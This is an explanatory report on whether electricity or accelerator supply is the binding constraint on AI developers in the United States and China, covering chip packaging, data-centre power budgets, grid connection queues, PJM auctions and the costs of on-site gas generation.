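# What limits AI developers in the United States and China: power supply, accelerator supply and the engineering each one rewards

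## What a binding constraint is, and how chips and power become usable compute

Companies that build large AI models, such as OpenAI, Google and Meta in the United States or DeepSeek and Huawei in China, train and run them on AI accelerators, which are chips that carry out huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. The best-known kinds are Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs), Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend series. An accelerator is useless until an operator has installed it in a data centre and connected it to electricity, so a developer's computing capacity, or "compute", depends on both chips and power, which come from very different industries. People disagree about which is scarcer in each country. The answer matters for policy, because the United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and for engineering, because a developer short of electricity has reason to build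 differently from one short of chips.

An input is a binding constraint when its shortage currently limits total output, so adding more of any other input does not increase output. A bakery with enough flour for 100 loaves but oven space for only 60 can bake 60, and more flour would not increase that number.

### From silicon wafer to rack

Designing an accelerator takes a year or longer, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, a guide from the policy research institute IAPS. Nearly all the leading designers then send their files to one manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan. Huawei, which export controls have cut off from TSMC, relies on a separate supply chain. A factory builds the circuits layer by layer on wafers, silicon discs 300 mm across, in hundreds of steps. Machines cut each finished wafer into rectangular chips called dies, and technicians test them.

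A logic die, the part that calculates, needs data faster than ordinary memory can deliver it. Accelerators therefore carry high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit right beside the processor. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of it. Joining the memory to the processor is a separate manufacturing step called advanced packaging. TSMC's version, CoWoS, places the die and the memory stacks on a thin silicon layer of very dense wiring, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI.

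Epoch AI's supply chain model assumes that TSMC completes the logic die about ten weeks before the finished accelerator ships, and that packaging starts about eight weeks before shipment. Packaging needs the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) at the start, so a missing HBM stack delays a finished die. Output is therefore limited by whichever is scarcest: logic dies, HBM or packaging capacity. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest chip designers used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and HBM in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies. Extra logic wafers alone would therefore have yielded few extra accelerators that year.

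Server makers mount the packaged chips on circuit boards, the boards in servers and the servers in racks. Nvidia's standard GB200 rack holds 72 GPUs in a cabinet a little over two metres tall. It draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a common rack in a data centre without AI, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Fans cannot remove that much heat from so small a space, so liquid coolant runs through metal plates on the chips. The coolant passes the heat to water, which carries it to cooling equipment outdoors.

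### From power plant to rack

A watt is a unit of power, the rate at which a device uses energy. One accelerator at full load draws around 1,000 watts, or one kilowatt (kW), about as much as a microwave oven, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). A megawatt (MW) is a thousand kilowatts, and a gigawatt (GW) is a thousand megawatts. Seattle uses about 1 GW on average. Epoch AI estimates that running every accelerator the major makers had sold by the end of 2025 would take about 30 GW, close to New York State's peak demand.

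Electricity leaves a power plant on high-voltage transmission lines, and transformers at a substation near the data centre lower the voltage. Before a new plant or a large user can join the grid, the grid operator has to study the effect on everyone else and approve the connection, and a utility may have to build lines and substations. This process, called interconnection, can take far longer than building the data centre. Some developers bypass it with on-site generation, which means building power plants beside the data centre to supply it directly. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, was planned to start on its own gas generators and add grid power later.

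The electrical equipment inside a data centre also limits how much power its chips can use. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta site with 150 MW and about 83,000 GB200 GPUs. Main switchboards, rated at around 3 MW each, feed smaller switchboards, which feed panels rated at up to 197.5 kW, which in turn feed the racks. A Meta rack holds 36 GPUs and has a budget of about 49 kW, so one panel can supply four. Each device has its own limit. More than half of the main switchboards had at least 160 kW to spare, while 13% had less than 50 kW, and Meta's engineers estimate that such imbalance can leave up to 10% of the site's power unusable. They could not simply move GPU racks to the switchboards with more spare capacity, because that would have meant re-laying the optical fibre.

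Accelerators account for less than half of the power a data centre draws. Epoch AI estimates that at sites with GB200 systems, the servers need 1.53 times the power of their GPUs, because they also contain processors, internal links and storage. Network switches and other computing equipment multiply that by 1.14, and cooling and electrical losses by another 1.4. The combined factor is 2.44, so a 1,000-watt chip needs about 2.4 kW at the site's connection. These figures come largely from reference designs, and real buildings vary, especially in their cooling. Meta's site provides a rough check. Its budget of 150 MW for 83,000 GPUs works out to 1.8 kW per GPU, excluding most of the building's cooling, and the planners had limited each GPU to 960 watts.

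All of this concerns peak capacity. Average consumption is typically 60–80% of capacity, according to Epoch AI, but the operator still needs a connection big enough for peak demand. A country's annual electricity output is therefore a poor guide to how many racks it can power.

### The basic model

Powered compute means accelerators that are installed, supplied with electricity and able to run work. Their number is the smaller of two quantities:

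powered compute = min(accelerators held, power available ÷ power per accelerator)

"Power per accelerator" includes each accelerator's share of the servers, network and cooling. Ardestani and colleagues plan Meta's sites with a similar formula, but in place of the number of accelerators held, they use a physical cap on the number of GPUs, set by limits such as floor space and the number of ports on the network switches. At the 150 MW site, the power budget had room for about 86,000 GPUs, but the network and other limits kept the actual number to around 83,000. The binding constraint can therefore be something other than chips or power, which a model with only those two inputs will not capture.

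A hypothetical site with 100 MW of power can run about 66,700 accelerators if each needs 1.5 kW with everything included (100,000 kW / 1.5 kW). What the operator should buy next depends on how many accelerators are already in the building.

| Accelerators held | Accelerators running | Unused power | One more accelerator adds | One more megawatt adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 50,000 | 25 MW | 1 running accelerator | nothing |
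| about 66,700 | about 66,700 | none | nothing | nothing |
| 80,000 | about 66,700 | none | nothing | about 667 running accelerators |

The last two columns show shadow prices. A shadow price is the extra output gained from one more unit of a limited input. McCarl and Spreen (2020) describe it in *Duality in Linear Programming* as the "marginal value of each constraint's resources". It is zero when the input is not binding, and it holds only near the current position. The operator with 80,000 accelerators gains from the next 20 MW, which would power the 13,300 that are idle, but gains nothing from any power beyond that.

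In the middle row, both inputs are fully used, but adding only accelerators or only power would not increase compute because each needs the other. The operator has to buy both together. Course notes from the University of Lisbon's *Applied Operations Research* cover the general case, in which a constraint holds exactly but has a shadow price of zero because a second constraint keeps output at the same level. A developer that plans well should end up near the point where both inputs are fully used, which may be one reason why the same industry complains about both chips and power.

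Engineers can also reduce the power each accelerator needs. If they cut it by a tenth, to 1.35 kW, the operator with 80,000 accelerators can run about 74,000 of them instead of 66,700. The operator with 50,000 gets a smaller electricity bill but no extra compute.

The formula treats all accelerators as alike, which is a serious simplification when comparing countries. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia with 170 MW for computing equipment and an estimated 81,000 "H100-equivalents", each equal to the capacity of one Nvidia H100, a 2022 chip. Meta's engineers projected that a GB200 would do the training work of 2.4 H100s, which puts their 150 MW site at about 200,000 H100-equivalents. The two counts are measured differently, so the ratio between them is approximate, but Huawei's chips clearly deliver much less computation per megawatt than GB200s.

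### Why the answer differs by firm, site, country and year

Firms that ordered at different times hold different mixes of chips and power. In 2025 *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, described the largest cloud companies as unable to power the chips they already had. The same year, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, named power as the main bottleneck on new data centres, Tom's Hardware reported. In 2026 TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors that cloud companies had started work on their power supply five or six years earlier and now told him that "silicon from TSMC is a bottleneck", in remarks quoted by the newsletter Stratechery. Customers who want more wafers have a motive to tell TSMC this, but both accounts can be true of different companies, or of the same company a year apart.

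Location matters because an operator can ship accelerators across a continent in days but cannot move a grid connection. Suppose one company owns two copies of the 100 MW site, one with 50,000 accelerators and one with 80,000. In total, it has 130,000 accelerators and enough power for about 133,300. Yet only about 116,700 can run, because the spare power is at one site and the spare accelerators are at the other. National totals miss the same kind of mismatch, which always makes them overstate usable compute.

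The size of a country's grid makes a large difference to how easily it can power AI data centres. Epoch AI projected that American AI data centres would need 20 to 30 GW by late 2027. Thirty gigawatts is about 5% of average power generation in the United States and 2.5% in China, but 90% in the United Kingdom. Chip supply varies just as much. According to the University of Washington's *The Mirror Scarcity*, a Chinese company could in principle build a 100 MW campus in Inner Mongolia within a year and then be unable to get enough accelerators to fill it.

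The binding constraint also changes over time, so a claim about it needs a date. A shortage draws investment until some other input becomes the scarce one. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, lists packaging and data-centre power among the earlier constraints of the AI boom and puts the industry "firmly in the silicon shortage phase" by March 2026.

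### Unavailable, late and expensive

"Short of power" can mean that power is unavailable, that it is late or that it is expensive, and these claims need different evidence.

Power is unavailable if nobody can supply it at any price within the period that matters. The power term in the formula is then fixed. CSIS comes closest to claiming this for the United States. It finds effectively no spare generating capacity at the national level, so each new gigawatt of data centres needs a matching gigawatt of dependable supply in the same grid-planning region. But this finding covers only existing plants, and developers can build new ones.

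Power is late when it arrives after the accelerators. CSIS reports waits of up to seven years in Northern Virginia, the world's largest data-centre market, and says developers care far more about "speed-to-power", the time until a site gets its electricity, than about price. Delay matters because accelerators age quickly. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between the release of a leading chip and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. A chip bought at the start of a seven-year wait would probably be too old for frontier training by the time the site was connected.

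Power is expensive rather than unavailable if a developer can get it soon by paying more. When xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, faced a long wait for grid power in Memphis, it rented mobile gas generators, which produce electricity at a far higher cost per unit than a large power plant. Ostrovsky (2026) notes in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that xAI brought a 140 MW data centre online in 122 days this way. The case is evidence that power was available, but that grid power was late and fast power was expensive.

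The invented site shows why a developer might pay so much. Each missing megawatt leaves 667 accelerators idle. At $34,000 each, the H100's price at release, they would cost about $23 million. At 15 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, the range of average American prices since 2000 that Ostrovsky charts, a megawatt used all year costs between $1.3 million and $1.8 million. An operator short of power could pay several times the usual rate and still profit, provided that the accelerators produce enough value. The exact limit depends on how that value is calculated. *The Precise Management Meaning of a Shadow Price*, a note on operations research, warns against reading a shadow price as simply the most that one should pay for another unit. If the ordinary electricity bill has already been subtracted from the value of a running accelerator, the shadow price is the most worth paying on top of that bill.

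A long queue for grid connections is therefore good evidence that grid power is late, but only weak evidence that a rich company cannot get any. Juan Arismendi-Zambrano, a finance scholar at University College Dublin, similarly told Live Science that the shortage comes less from a global lack of electricity than from local bottlenecks where large data centres are built quickly.

### Five positions

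The most common contrast, between an America short of power and a China short of chips, combines two separate claims. Three other positions compete with it or qualify it. CSIS and Meta's engineers hold that electricity is what limits developers in the United States. Ostrovsky thinks American developers can probably buy enough power, because energy costs little compared with the hardware. Chiam and colleagues argue that chips and memory are the limit everywhere, whatever the state of the local grid. On China, the think tank CFR argues that developers lack accelerators and that the shortage will get worse. Others answer that China's plentiful electricity makes up for weaker chips, since a developer with spare power can run more of them. By the formula, that works only as long as China has enough of the weaker chips.

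## The case that electric power limits American developers

In May 2026 Ardestani and colleagues, engineers at Meta, called the supply of electricity "now the most significant bottleneck" on the way to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at nearly any intellectual task. They ranked it above the supply of accelerators. Their evidence is mostly about how slowly the grid grows. The combined capacity of American power plants rose by 41 GW, from 1,189 GW in 2023 to 1,230 GW in 2024, while OpenAI alone has announced plans for tens of gigawatts of computing.

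Several chief executives have said that power limits AI. In 2025 Microsoft's Satya Nadella said he had chips that he could not plug in, and Elon Musk argued at Davos in January 2026 that electricity limits AI. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026), a magazine article that blames the grid connection process, collects three more statements. Jensen Huang of Nvidia expects every future data centre to be "power-limited". Mark Zuckerberg said Meta would build bigger training clusters "if we could get the energy to do it", and Sam Altman of OpenAI told Congress that the abundance of energy would limit the abundance of AI. Nadella's remark is the most useful evidence because it describes something that had already happened. If a company has accelerators in storage for lack of power, then power is its binding constraint, at least at that moment.

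All of these people gain something by saying that power is the limit. Nvidia sells its newer chips partly on how much more they compute per watt, so a customer who worries about power has a reason to upgrade. A cloud company with customers waiting would rather blame the grid than its own planning. Musk's Tesla sells batteries to utilities, and Altman was addressing legislators who can change the rules on permits. Meta's engineers have less at stake, but their site is an imperfect example because the network and other limits capped the number of GPUs slightly before electricity did.

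The best-known estimate of how much power American AI will need comes from *Build AI in America* (2025), a policy paper by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. It puts the industry's requirement at 50 GW or more by 2028, a figure that rests largely on other organisations' forecasts. One of these, from SemiAnalysis, had American AI needing 56 GW by 2028 for computing equipment alone, without cooling. Anthropic separately estimated the power needed for training runs, the long computations that produce new models. It expected one frontier run to need a 2 GW data centre in 2027 and a 5 GW one in 2028. With a handful of companies competing, that comes to 20 to 25 GW for training, and running the finished models for users would take about as much again, or more. In July 2025 Anthropic expected infrastructure to start limiting American AI significantly by about 2028. A high estimate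 strengthens the case for Anthropic's requests to the government, which included federal land for data centres, faster environmental reviews and loans for makers of grid equipment.

The prospectus for Anthropic's 2026 share offering names local opposition to data centres as a key risk, according to 0dev's *Anthropic IPO Prospectus Lists Public Resistance to AI as Key Risk*, an unsigned summary. This is weak evidence, since lawyers put most foreseeable risks into a prospectus. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, the analyst Harrison Rolfes called compute and energy the company's biggest hurdles, but this does not show which of the two runs out first.

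### New power plants

The 41 GW figure is for 2024, and construction has sped up since then. According to *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026) from EIA, the federal energy statistics agency, power plant developers added 53 GW in 2025, the most since 2002, and planned another 86 GW for 2026. These are gross additions, whereas the 41 GW figure is net of plant closures. Owners planned to close 12.3 GW in 2025 but closed only 4.6 GW, after emergency orders from the Department of Energy. They planned to close nearly 11 GW in 2026, according to EIA data in Mining Connection's *EIA: Retirement Delays of U.S. Electric Generating Capacity May Continue in 2026* (2026). Subtracting closures gives net growth of about 48 GW in 2025 and, if every plan holds, 75 GW in 2026.

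Those totals overstate how much power the grid will gain, though. The plans for 2026 consist of 43.4 GW of solar, 24 GW of batteries, 11.8 GW of wind and only 6.3 GW of gas. A solar farm reaches its rated capacity only around midday. Batteries generate nothing, although they can move midday solar power into the evening, when it is worth more. At typical average outputs over the year (a quarter of capacity for solar, a third for wind and 60% for gas), all the plants planned for 2026 would together average about 18 or 19 GW.

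Generating capacity that can run at any hour has barely grown. According to the trade magazine North American Clean Energy (2026), gas capacity rose by 6.3 GW between June 2025 and May 2026, while coal fell by 2.2 GW and nuclear hardly changed, for a net gain of about 4 GW. Much of the new solar and battery capacity is also far from the largest data-centre market, in Virginia. Texas accounts for 40% of the solar and 53% of the battery capacity planned for 2026.

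The United States has enough electricity over the year as a whole. The American Public Power Association's *America’s Electricity Generation Capacity 2026 Update* (2026) counts nearly 1,400 GW of capacity. The EIA expects power plants to generate about 4,390 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) in 2026, according to a December 2026 report by EconoTimes, which is an average of only about 500 GW. Part of the difference is solar and wind capacity that operators can't switch on at will, but grid operators also keep many plants for a few hours of extreme demand. Works in Progress notes that 42% of capacity in Texas went unused for half of the time in 2024. A data centre that runs day and night adds to demand in those extreme hours too, so planners care more about dependable capacity at the peak than about annual output.

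One popular comparison exaggerates the gap. *A ‘mismatch in timing’* (Arshad, 2026), published in Fortune, reports a calculation by the insurance broker Howden that power to data centres has grown by 19% a year since 2000 and the grid's capacity by 2%. But data centres took only about 5% of capacity in 2025, so a 19% increase in their use is about 1% of the grid's capacity, or half of what the grid adds in a year. If both rates held, data centres would absorb all new capacity by around 2030. The trend is unsustainable, but it does not show that the grid had already fallen behind in 2026.

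### Waiting for a connection

A new power plant can't supply the grid until the grid operator connects it. The median plant waited less than 20 months for this in 2005 and 55 months in 2023, according to Works in Progress. The operator first simulates the grid at peak demand with the new plant included and works out what upgrades the grid would need. The plant's developer sees the price and decides whether to go on. Engineers then design the physical connection and quote a second price. The utility starts on the upgrades only after the developer signs an agreement. The median time from connection request to signature was 34 months for agreements signed in 2023.

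Withdrawals slow the process. When a developer drops out, the upgrades it would have paid for disappear from the simulation, and the operator may have to repeat its studies of the projects further back. In one extreme case, a repeated study raised a wind farm's bill for grid upgrades from $33.5 million to $99 million after the farm had started operating. A project that needs a new transmission line can wait even longer. Anthropic cites an average of more than ten years for lines completed since 2005.

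Large users wait in a separate queue. CSIS found waits of up to seven years in Northern Virginia. In October 2025, data centres with a combined demand of 143.5 GW were seeking connections to the Texas grid run by ERCOT. The highest demand ERCOT had ever served, from all its customers, was 85.9 GW.

Rob Gramlich, president of the consulting firm Grid Strategies, told Fortune there was a "mismatch in timing" between data centres and the grid. After some 25 years of nearly flat demand, he said, utilities "got out of practice" at building. Kathryn Burke of the insurance firm Marsh expects 50% to 60% of data-centre projects to miss the one-to-two-year schedules that developers count on, Arshad reports. Marsh earns money from this kind of risk, but her estimate is consistent with the waiting times. Anthropic calculated in 2025 that a gigawatt-scale data centre could take up to two years to build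 and needed nearly all its permits first, so a site due to open in 2028 needed its approvals by 2026.

### Transformers and gas turbines

Equipment is also slow to arrive. American makers of transformers and circuit breakers had lead times of about three years in 2025, according to Anthropic, and buying from abroad exposes a project to sudden supply interruptions.

New gas plants also need turbines. Shortages and rising prices "are already making new gas plants more expensive and slower to build", David Villagrana of the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF) told DiGangi (2026), in *Fossil fuel generation pipeline rebounds while new clean generation slows*. EDF campaigns for clean power and has a motive to stress the troubles of gas, but its own analysis shows that developers still want to build. *An Inflection Point for the U.S. Power Sector* (Taylor and Reolfi, 2026) uses EIA data to track 51.6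 GW of fossil-fuel plants planned at the start of 2025. Developers had cancelled only 1.5 GW by the end of that year. They would presumably have cancelled more if turbines were impossible to get, so the shortage seems to delay plants and raise their cost without stopping most of them.

### The shortfall in PJM

PJM runs the largest American grid, which serves 67 million people in the District of Columbia and 13 states, including Virginia. It holds auctions in which it pays power plant owners to have their plants available in a future year. It credits each plant with the output it can be expected to deliver when the system is under most strain, not its full capacity, which is why solar makes up only 1% of the supply PJM has secured.

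In July 2026 PJM bought capacity for the year starting in mid-2028 and fell 6,831 MW short of its own requirement. According to PJM (2026), only 525 MW of what it bought came from new plants and upgrades, while its forecast of peak demand had risen by about 2,000 MW since the previous auction. The total bought rose by 3,733 MW, but much of the increase came from PJM crediting existing gas plants with more output, or from plants that had skipped the previous auction.

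PJM still met its target in the mid-2025 auction, even though forecast peak demand had grown by more than 5,400 MW and new plants and upgrades added nearly 2,700 MW. In that December's auction it fell 6,517 MW short, the first miss since the auctions began in 2007.

A shortfall of this kind means accepting a higher risk of supply failure than PJM's standard of one in ten years. It does not mean that there will be blackouts or that PJM will refuse new customers. PJM still expects reserves of 14.7% above peak demand for the year from mid-2028.

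The price cap makes the result harder to interpret. PJM and the state governors agreed on the cap to protect consumers, and prices reached it in all three auctions, at between $325 and $333 per megawatt per day. Shortages are to be expected when buyers may not bid higher, and PJM acknowledges in its *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) that such a cap can reduce investment. Even so, lifting the cap would not have filled the gap at once. In December 2025, according to PJM, owners asked for more than the cap for only about 810 MW, an eighth of the shortfall. In July 2026 PJM left 1,277 MW of offers unbought, less than a fifth of the shortfall. A higher price would have to attract new plants, whose builders would then face the waits for connections and turbines.

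PJM's independent market monitor attributes nearly half of the $63.6 billion in charges from the last four capacity auctions to data centres (Howland, 2026, *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs*). In August PJM asked federal regulators to approve a special auction to cover its capacity shortfall. It expects that data centres could add 70 GW of demand by 2038 (Howland, 2026, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*). Another grid operator, ERCOT, has forecast that it will not have enough power to meet demand in the summer of 2028.

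### Local refusals

On 3 November 2026 American voters rejected data-centre development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, Arshad reports. Opponents had probably already organised in the places that held these votes, so the results overstate hostility elsewhere. But a national survey that summer found 61% of adults against new data centres in their own area, and 70% of those under 30.

Anger over electricity bills is one reason to think that power limits American developers. Cheng Feng and Fengqi You of Cornell University estimated that data centres raised wholesale power prices in 2025 by almost 20% in the southern San Francisco Bay Area and by nearly 17% around Dallas. In the four grids they studied, data centres paid $3.12 billion of the $8.25 billion in infrastructure costs that came with their growth. Developers have noticed the anger, and Anthropic has promised to cover the price increases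 its data centres cause where new power plants are not yet running, and to cut the centres' consumption when demand peaks.

A refusal stops one site, and the company can usually look for another. But it may lose its place in the connection queue by moving, so refusals mainly delay new computing capacity further.

### How much electricity data centres will need

The most detailed public forecast comes from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which does research for the Department of Energy. Its *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, June 2026) estimates that data centres used 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7% of American electricity. Its central estimate for 2030 is 649 TWh, or 11.8%, with the share ranging from 9.5% to 15.3%.

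Smith and colleagues estimate data centers' electricity use from market researchers' figures for the servers and accelerators that manufacturers ship each year. They work out how many of these are running at any time, assuming that an accelerator lasts five years, and multiply by the average power each one draws. They then add storage, networks and cooling. The average draw depends heavily on how busy the machines are. For 2030, they assume that servers run at 80% of their capacity when training models but only 20% when answering users. If servers ran at 30% when answering users, and idle servers drew 30% of their maximum power instead of 20%, the 2030 total would rise to 782 TWh.

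The shipment figures are uncertain. Since the laboratory's previous report in 2024, market researchers have cut their forecasts of accelerator shipments in 2030 by as much as half but raised their revenue forecasts, because they now expect fewer, more powerful chips. They also count all the world's custom AI chips, such as Google's TPUs, as American, although Google runs some of its TPUs abroad.

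A bigger problem for identifying what limits developers is that Smith and colleagues leave the availability of grid power out of their model. They assume every chip that reaches the United States will run. They therefore estimate how much electricity developers would use if they never ran short of it, which cannot show whether developers will run short.

EPRI, a research institute that works with electric utilities, uses a different method. It counts the data centres operating, under construction or announced in each state, and makes assumptions about how many of the planned ones will open. In *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026), EPRI estimates that data centres will use 9% to 17% of American electricity by 2030, a range 60% higher than in its earlier scenarios. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, published a much lower figure in early 2025, using a method similar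 to Berkeley Lab's but older shipment data.

| Forecast for 2030 | What it counts | Data centres' use | Share of US electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues | servers and accelerators shipped | 649 TWh (521–843) | 11.8% (9.5–15.3%) |
| EPRI | data centres operating, being built or announced | about 390–800 TWh | 9–17% |
| IEA (2025) | equipment shipments | about 430 TWh | – |

The first two estimates overlap, which is mildly reassuring because errors in chip shipments and errors in construction plans have different causes. People still cite an older Berkeley Lab figure of up to 12% by 2028, as Arshad did in November 2026, but that was the top of a range. The laboratory's new estimate for 2028 is 464 TWh, near the middle of that range.

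Berkeley Lab's central estimate implies that the average draw of data centres will grow by about 8.7 GW a year until 2030. The plants planned for 2026 would generate roughly twice that, so construction at its current pace could meet the growth from data centres alone. But forecasts from NERC, which oversees the reliability of the grid, imply that all other users will need another 926 TWh by 2030, or about 17.6 GW more each year. The combined increase of around 26 GW a year is more than even a record year of construction would supply. Existing plants would have to run for more hours to make up the difference, and there may not be enough of them to meet peak demand.

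### Why requests for power overstate demand

Companies had requested 143.5 GW of grid connections for data centres in Texas alone by October 2025. Smith and colleagues calculate from their central forecast that data centres nationwide will need 148 GW of connections in 2030. If that forecast is about right, many of the Texas requests will not lead to data centres, because Texas will not host nearly all of the country's data centres.

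The queue is long partly because joining it costs little and places go to whoever asks first. A developer who is unsure where to build can request connections at several sites and keep the one that comes soonest. Others apply before they have a customer. Works in Progress reports that developers withdrew 72% of all connection requests made since 2000. If data centres in Texas dropped out at the same rate, about 40 GW of requests would remain. Long waits also encourage speculative requests, because a developer who may need power in five years has to apply now. Those requests then lengthen the wait for everyone. Grid operators have started to ask for larger deposits and proof that a developer has land, but the backlog has continued to grow.

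Even a genuine request for a grid connection exceeds the data centre's average power use, because it covers peak demand plus a margin for backup and maintenance. Smith and colleagues estimate that data centres use around 50% of their connection capacity on average, though they say the figure is poorly documented. Their 649 TWh for 2030 is an average draw of 74 GW, which they divide by 50% to get 148 GW of connections. Comparing gigawatts requested with average gigawatts generated therefore overstates demand by a factor of about two.

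This also affects the 6,831 MW shortfall in PJM, which sets its requirement from a demand forecast that includes large data centres that have yet to open. If some never open, part of the shortfall will disappear. Taylor and Reolfi list uncertainty about data-centre demand among the obstacles to new gas plants. The inflated queue is therefore a poor measure of how much power developers need, but it makes real projects wait longer and gives investors a reason to hold back.

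### A delayed campus in New Mexico

In September 2026 the cloud company Oracle sent a force majeure notice to a unit of the investment firm Blue Owl that is developing a large data centre in New Mexico, citing delays in securing power, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Oracle triggers ‘force majeure’ on data centre project over power delays* (2026). Force majeure is a contract clause that excuses a company from its obligations when events beyond its control interfere. *Oracle (NYSE: ORCL) Issues Force Majeure Warning* (Prior, 2026) describes the site, Project Jupiter, as a 2.45 GW campus for OpenAI whose gas pipeline was running late. If each accelerator and its share of the site use about 2.4 kW, the campus could power around a million accelerators.

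Oracle wants protection from rent payments if the campus misses its planned 2028 opening, according to Free Press Journal's *Oracle Invokes Force Majeure On Massive New Mexico AI Data Center Project*, so it has a financial interest in naming a cause outside its control. It also said that it was not leaving the project. Because the opening was still two years away, the force majeure notice is evidence of a risk, and nobody yet had a million accelerators waiting for electricity. The hold-up was in the gas supply, so a developer that relies on gas plants to avoid a slow grid connection can still have to wait for a pipeline.

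## The case that American developers can get enough power by paying for it

A developer that can't wait for the grid can rent gas generators, install solar panels and batteries, agree to switch off when the grid is strained, or spread one training run over several sites. Most of these options cost more than ordinary grid power. Ostrovsky and other researchers at Epoch AI argue that the extra cost matters little to companies that spend tens of billions of dollars on accelerators. In December 2025, Anson Ho and three colleagues called power "less of a bottleneck than you think" in a newsletter listed in Epoch AI's *AI energy use*.

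### What electricity costs beside the hardware

Epoch AI estimates that building a data centre costs about $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. Computing hardware accounts for $30 billion, and the building, land, labour, cooling and electrical equipment account for the other $14 billion. In a separate model of a typical American site with GB200 systems, Epoch AI estimates a total cost of $8.5 billion a year, including financing, running costs and capital costs spread over the life of the equipment.

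Electricity is a small part of this. Epoch AI assumes that cooling and electrical losses add 14% to the power of the computing equipment, averaged over the year, and that the equipment draws 71% of its capacity, so the site uses about 7.1 TWh a year (1 GW × 1.14 × 0.71 × 8,760 hours). At 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, an average industrial price weighted towards the states with the most data-centre projects, that costs $590 million, or 7% of the total. The table shows the effect of paying more.

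| Price per kWh | Electricity per year | Total cost per year | Increase in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.3 cents | $0.6 billion | $8.5 billion | – |
| 16.7 cents (double) | $1.2 billion | $9.1 billion | 7% |
| 25 cents (triple) | $1.8 billion | $9.7 billion | 14% |
| 41.7 cents (five times) | $3.0 billion | $10.9 billion | 28% |

The broker Bernstein estimates a higher electricity cost of $1.3 billion a year, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*. Bernstein uses a price of 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, and its total matches a site that draws its full gigawatt all year. The lifespan of the chips affects annual cost far more than the price of power does. In Epoch AI's model, a one-gigawatt site costs $13 billion a year if the computing equipment lasts three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven.

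AI computing also earns far more than its electricity costs, though estimates of the revenue vary widely. In December 2025 SemiAnalysis estimated that renting out AI computing brings in $10 billion to $12 billion a year per gigawatt. By September 2026 it claimed that a gigawatt could earn $100 billion a year by selling a model's answers to paying customers. The higher figure applies to hardware that serves paying customers all the time, but developers also use much of their compute for research and free users. The lower estimate is enough for the argument because it is still about 17 times the electricity bill.

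Given these numbers, developers can outbid almost anyone for electricity, but that doesn't mean there is more of it to buy. At the capped price in PJM's auctions, about $333 per megawatt per day, a gigawatt of generating capacity costs around $120 million a year, or 1.4% of the data centre's cost. Developers could afford many times that, but the cap keeps the extra money from reaching the companies that build power plants.

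The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), also expects power supply to keep up. They estimate that the largest training run in 2030 will need 4 to 16 GW. They write that American efforts to build power infrastructure and connect data centres in different regions can probably support a run of around 10 GW, so energy bottlenecks "will likely not prevent compute scaling" before the end of the decade. But the upper part of their range is well above 10 GW. Their conclusion also covers only one developer powering one very large run, which is easier than powering everything that all developers want to build. They also list energy production among the constraints on which evidence is limited.

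### Gas generators beside the data centre

When xAI opened its Colossus data centre in Memphis in 2024, the grid supplied only 8 MW, according to the energy news site Latitude Media. About a dozen rented gas turbines supplied the rest. Each produced 16 MW and could travel on an ordinary long-haul truck, according to the SemiAnalysis report *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025). xAI added 34 truck-mounted gas engines from the supplier VoltaGrid, and by late 2025 it had more than 500 MW of turbines near its data centres.

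A data centre can run on its own generators until it is connected to the grid, then keep them as backup. Developers call this bridge power. Pandey and colleagues estimate that opening a 200 MW site six months early brings in an extra $1 billion to $1.2 billion.

Few companies can rent enough generators for a gigawatt, so most have to order new ones. The table gives prices and waiting times for smaller machines as of December 2025, using figures from Pandey and colleagues. The last row comes from Combined Cycle Journal's *Built megawatts are setting the pace for AI*. A combined-cycle plant uses the hot exhaust from its gas turbines to drive a steam turbine, which produces at least 50% more power from the same fuel.

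| Generator | Output of one unit | Cost per kW | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turbine adapted from a jet engine | 30–60 MW | $1,700–2,000 | 18–36 months for delivery |
| Industrial gas turbine | 5–50 MW | $1,500–1,800 | 12–36 months for delivery |
| Piston engine | 3–20 MW | $1,700–2,000 | 15–24 months for delivery |
| Large combined-cycle plant | hundreds of MW | about $3,000 | 5–7 years until it runs |

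Fuel cells, which make electricity from gas without burning it, are another option. They cost $3,000 to $4,000 per kilowatt, but workers can install them in a few weeks.

An off-grid site needs more generators than its demand suggests, because it can't draw on the grid when one fails. For a 200 MW data centre, Pandey and colleagues describe a fleet of 26 engines of 11 MW each. Twenty-three run at about 80% of capacity, so that the others can make up the difference if one fails, and three are spare. This redundancy is the main reason on-site power usually costs more than grid power. Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in SemiAnalysis's *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, estimate that a power plant for 1 GW of computing equipment costs about $5 billion, which adds roughly 11% to Epoch AI's figure of $44 billion.

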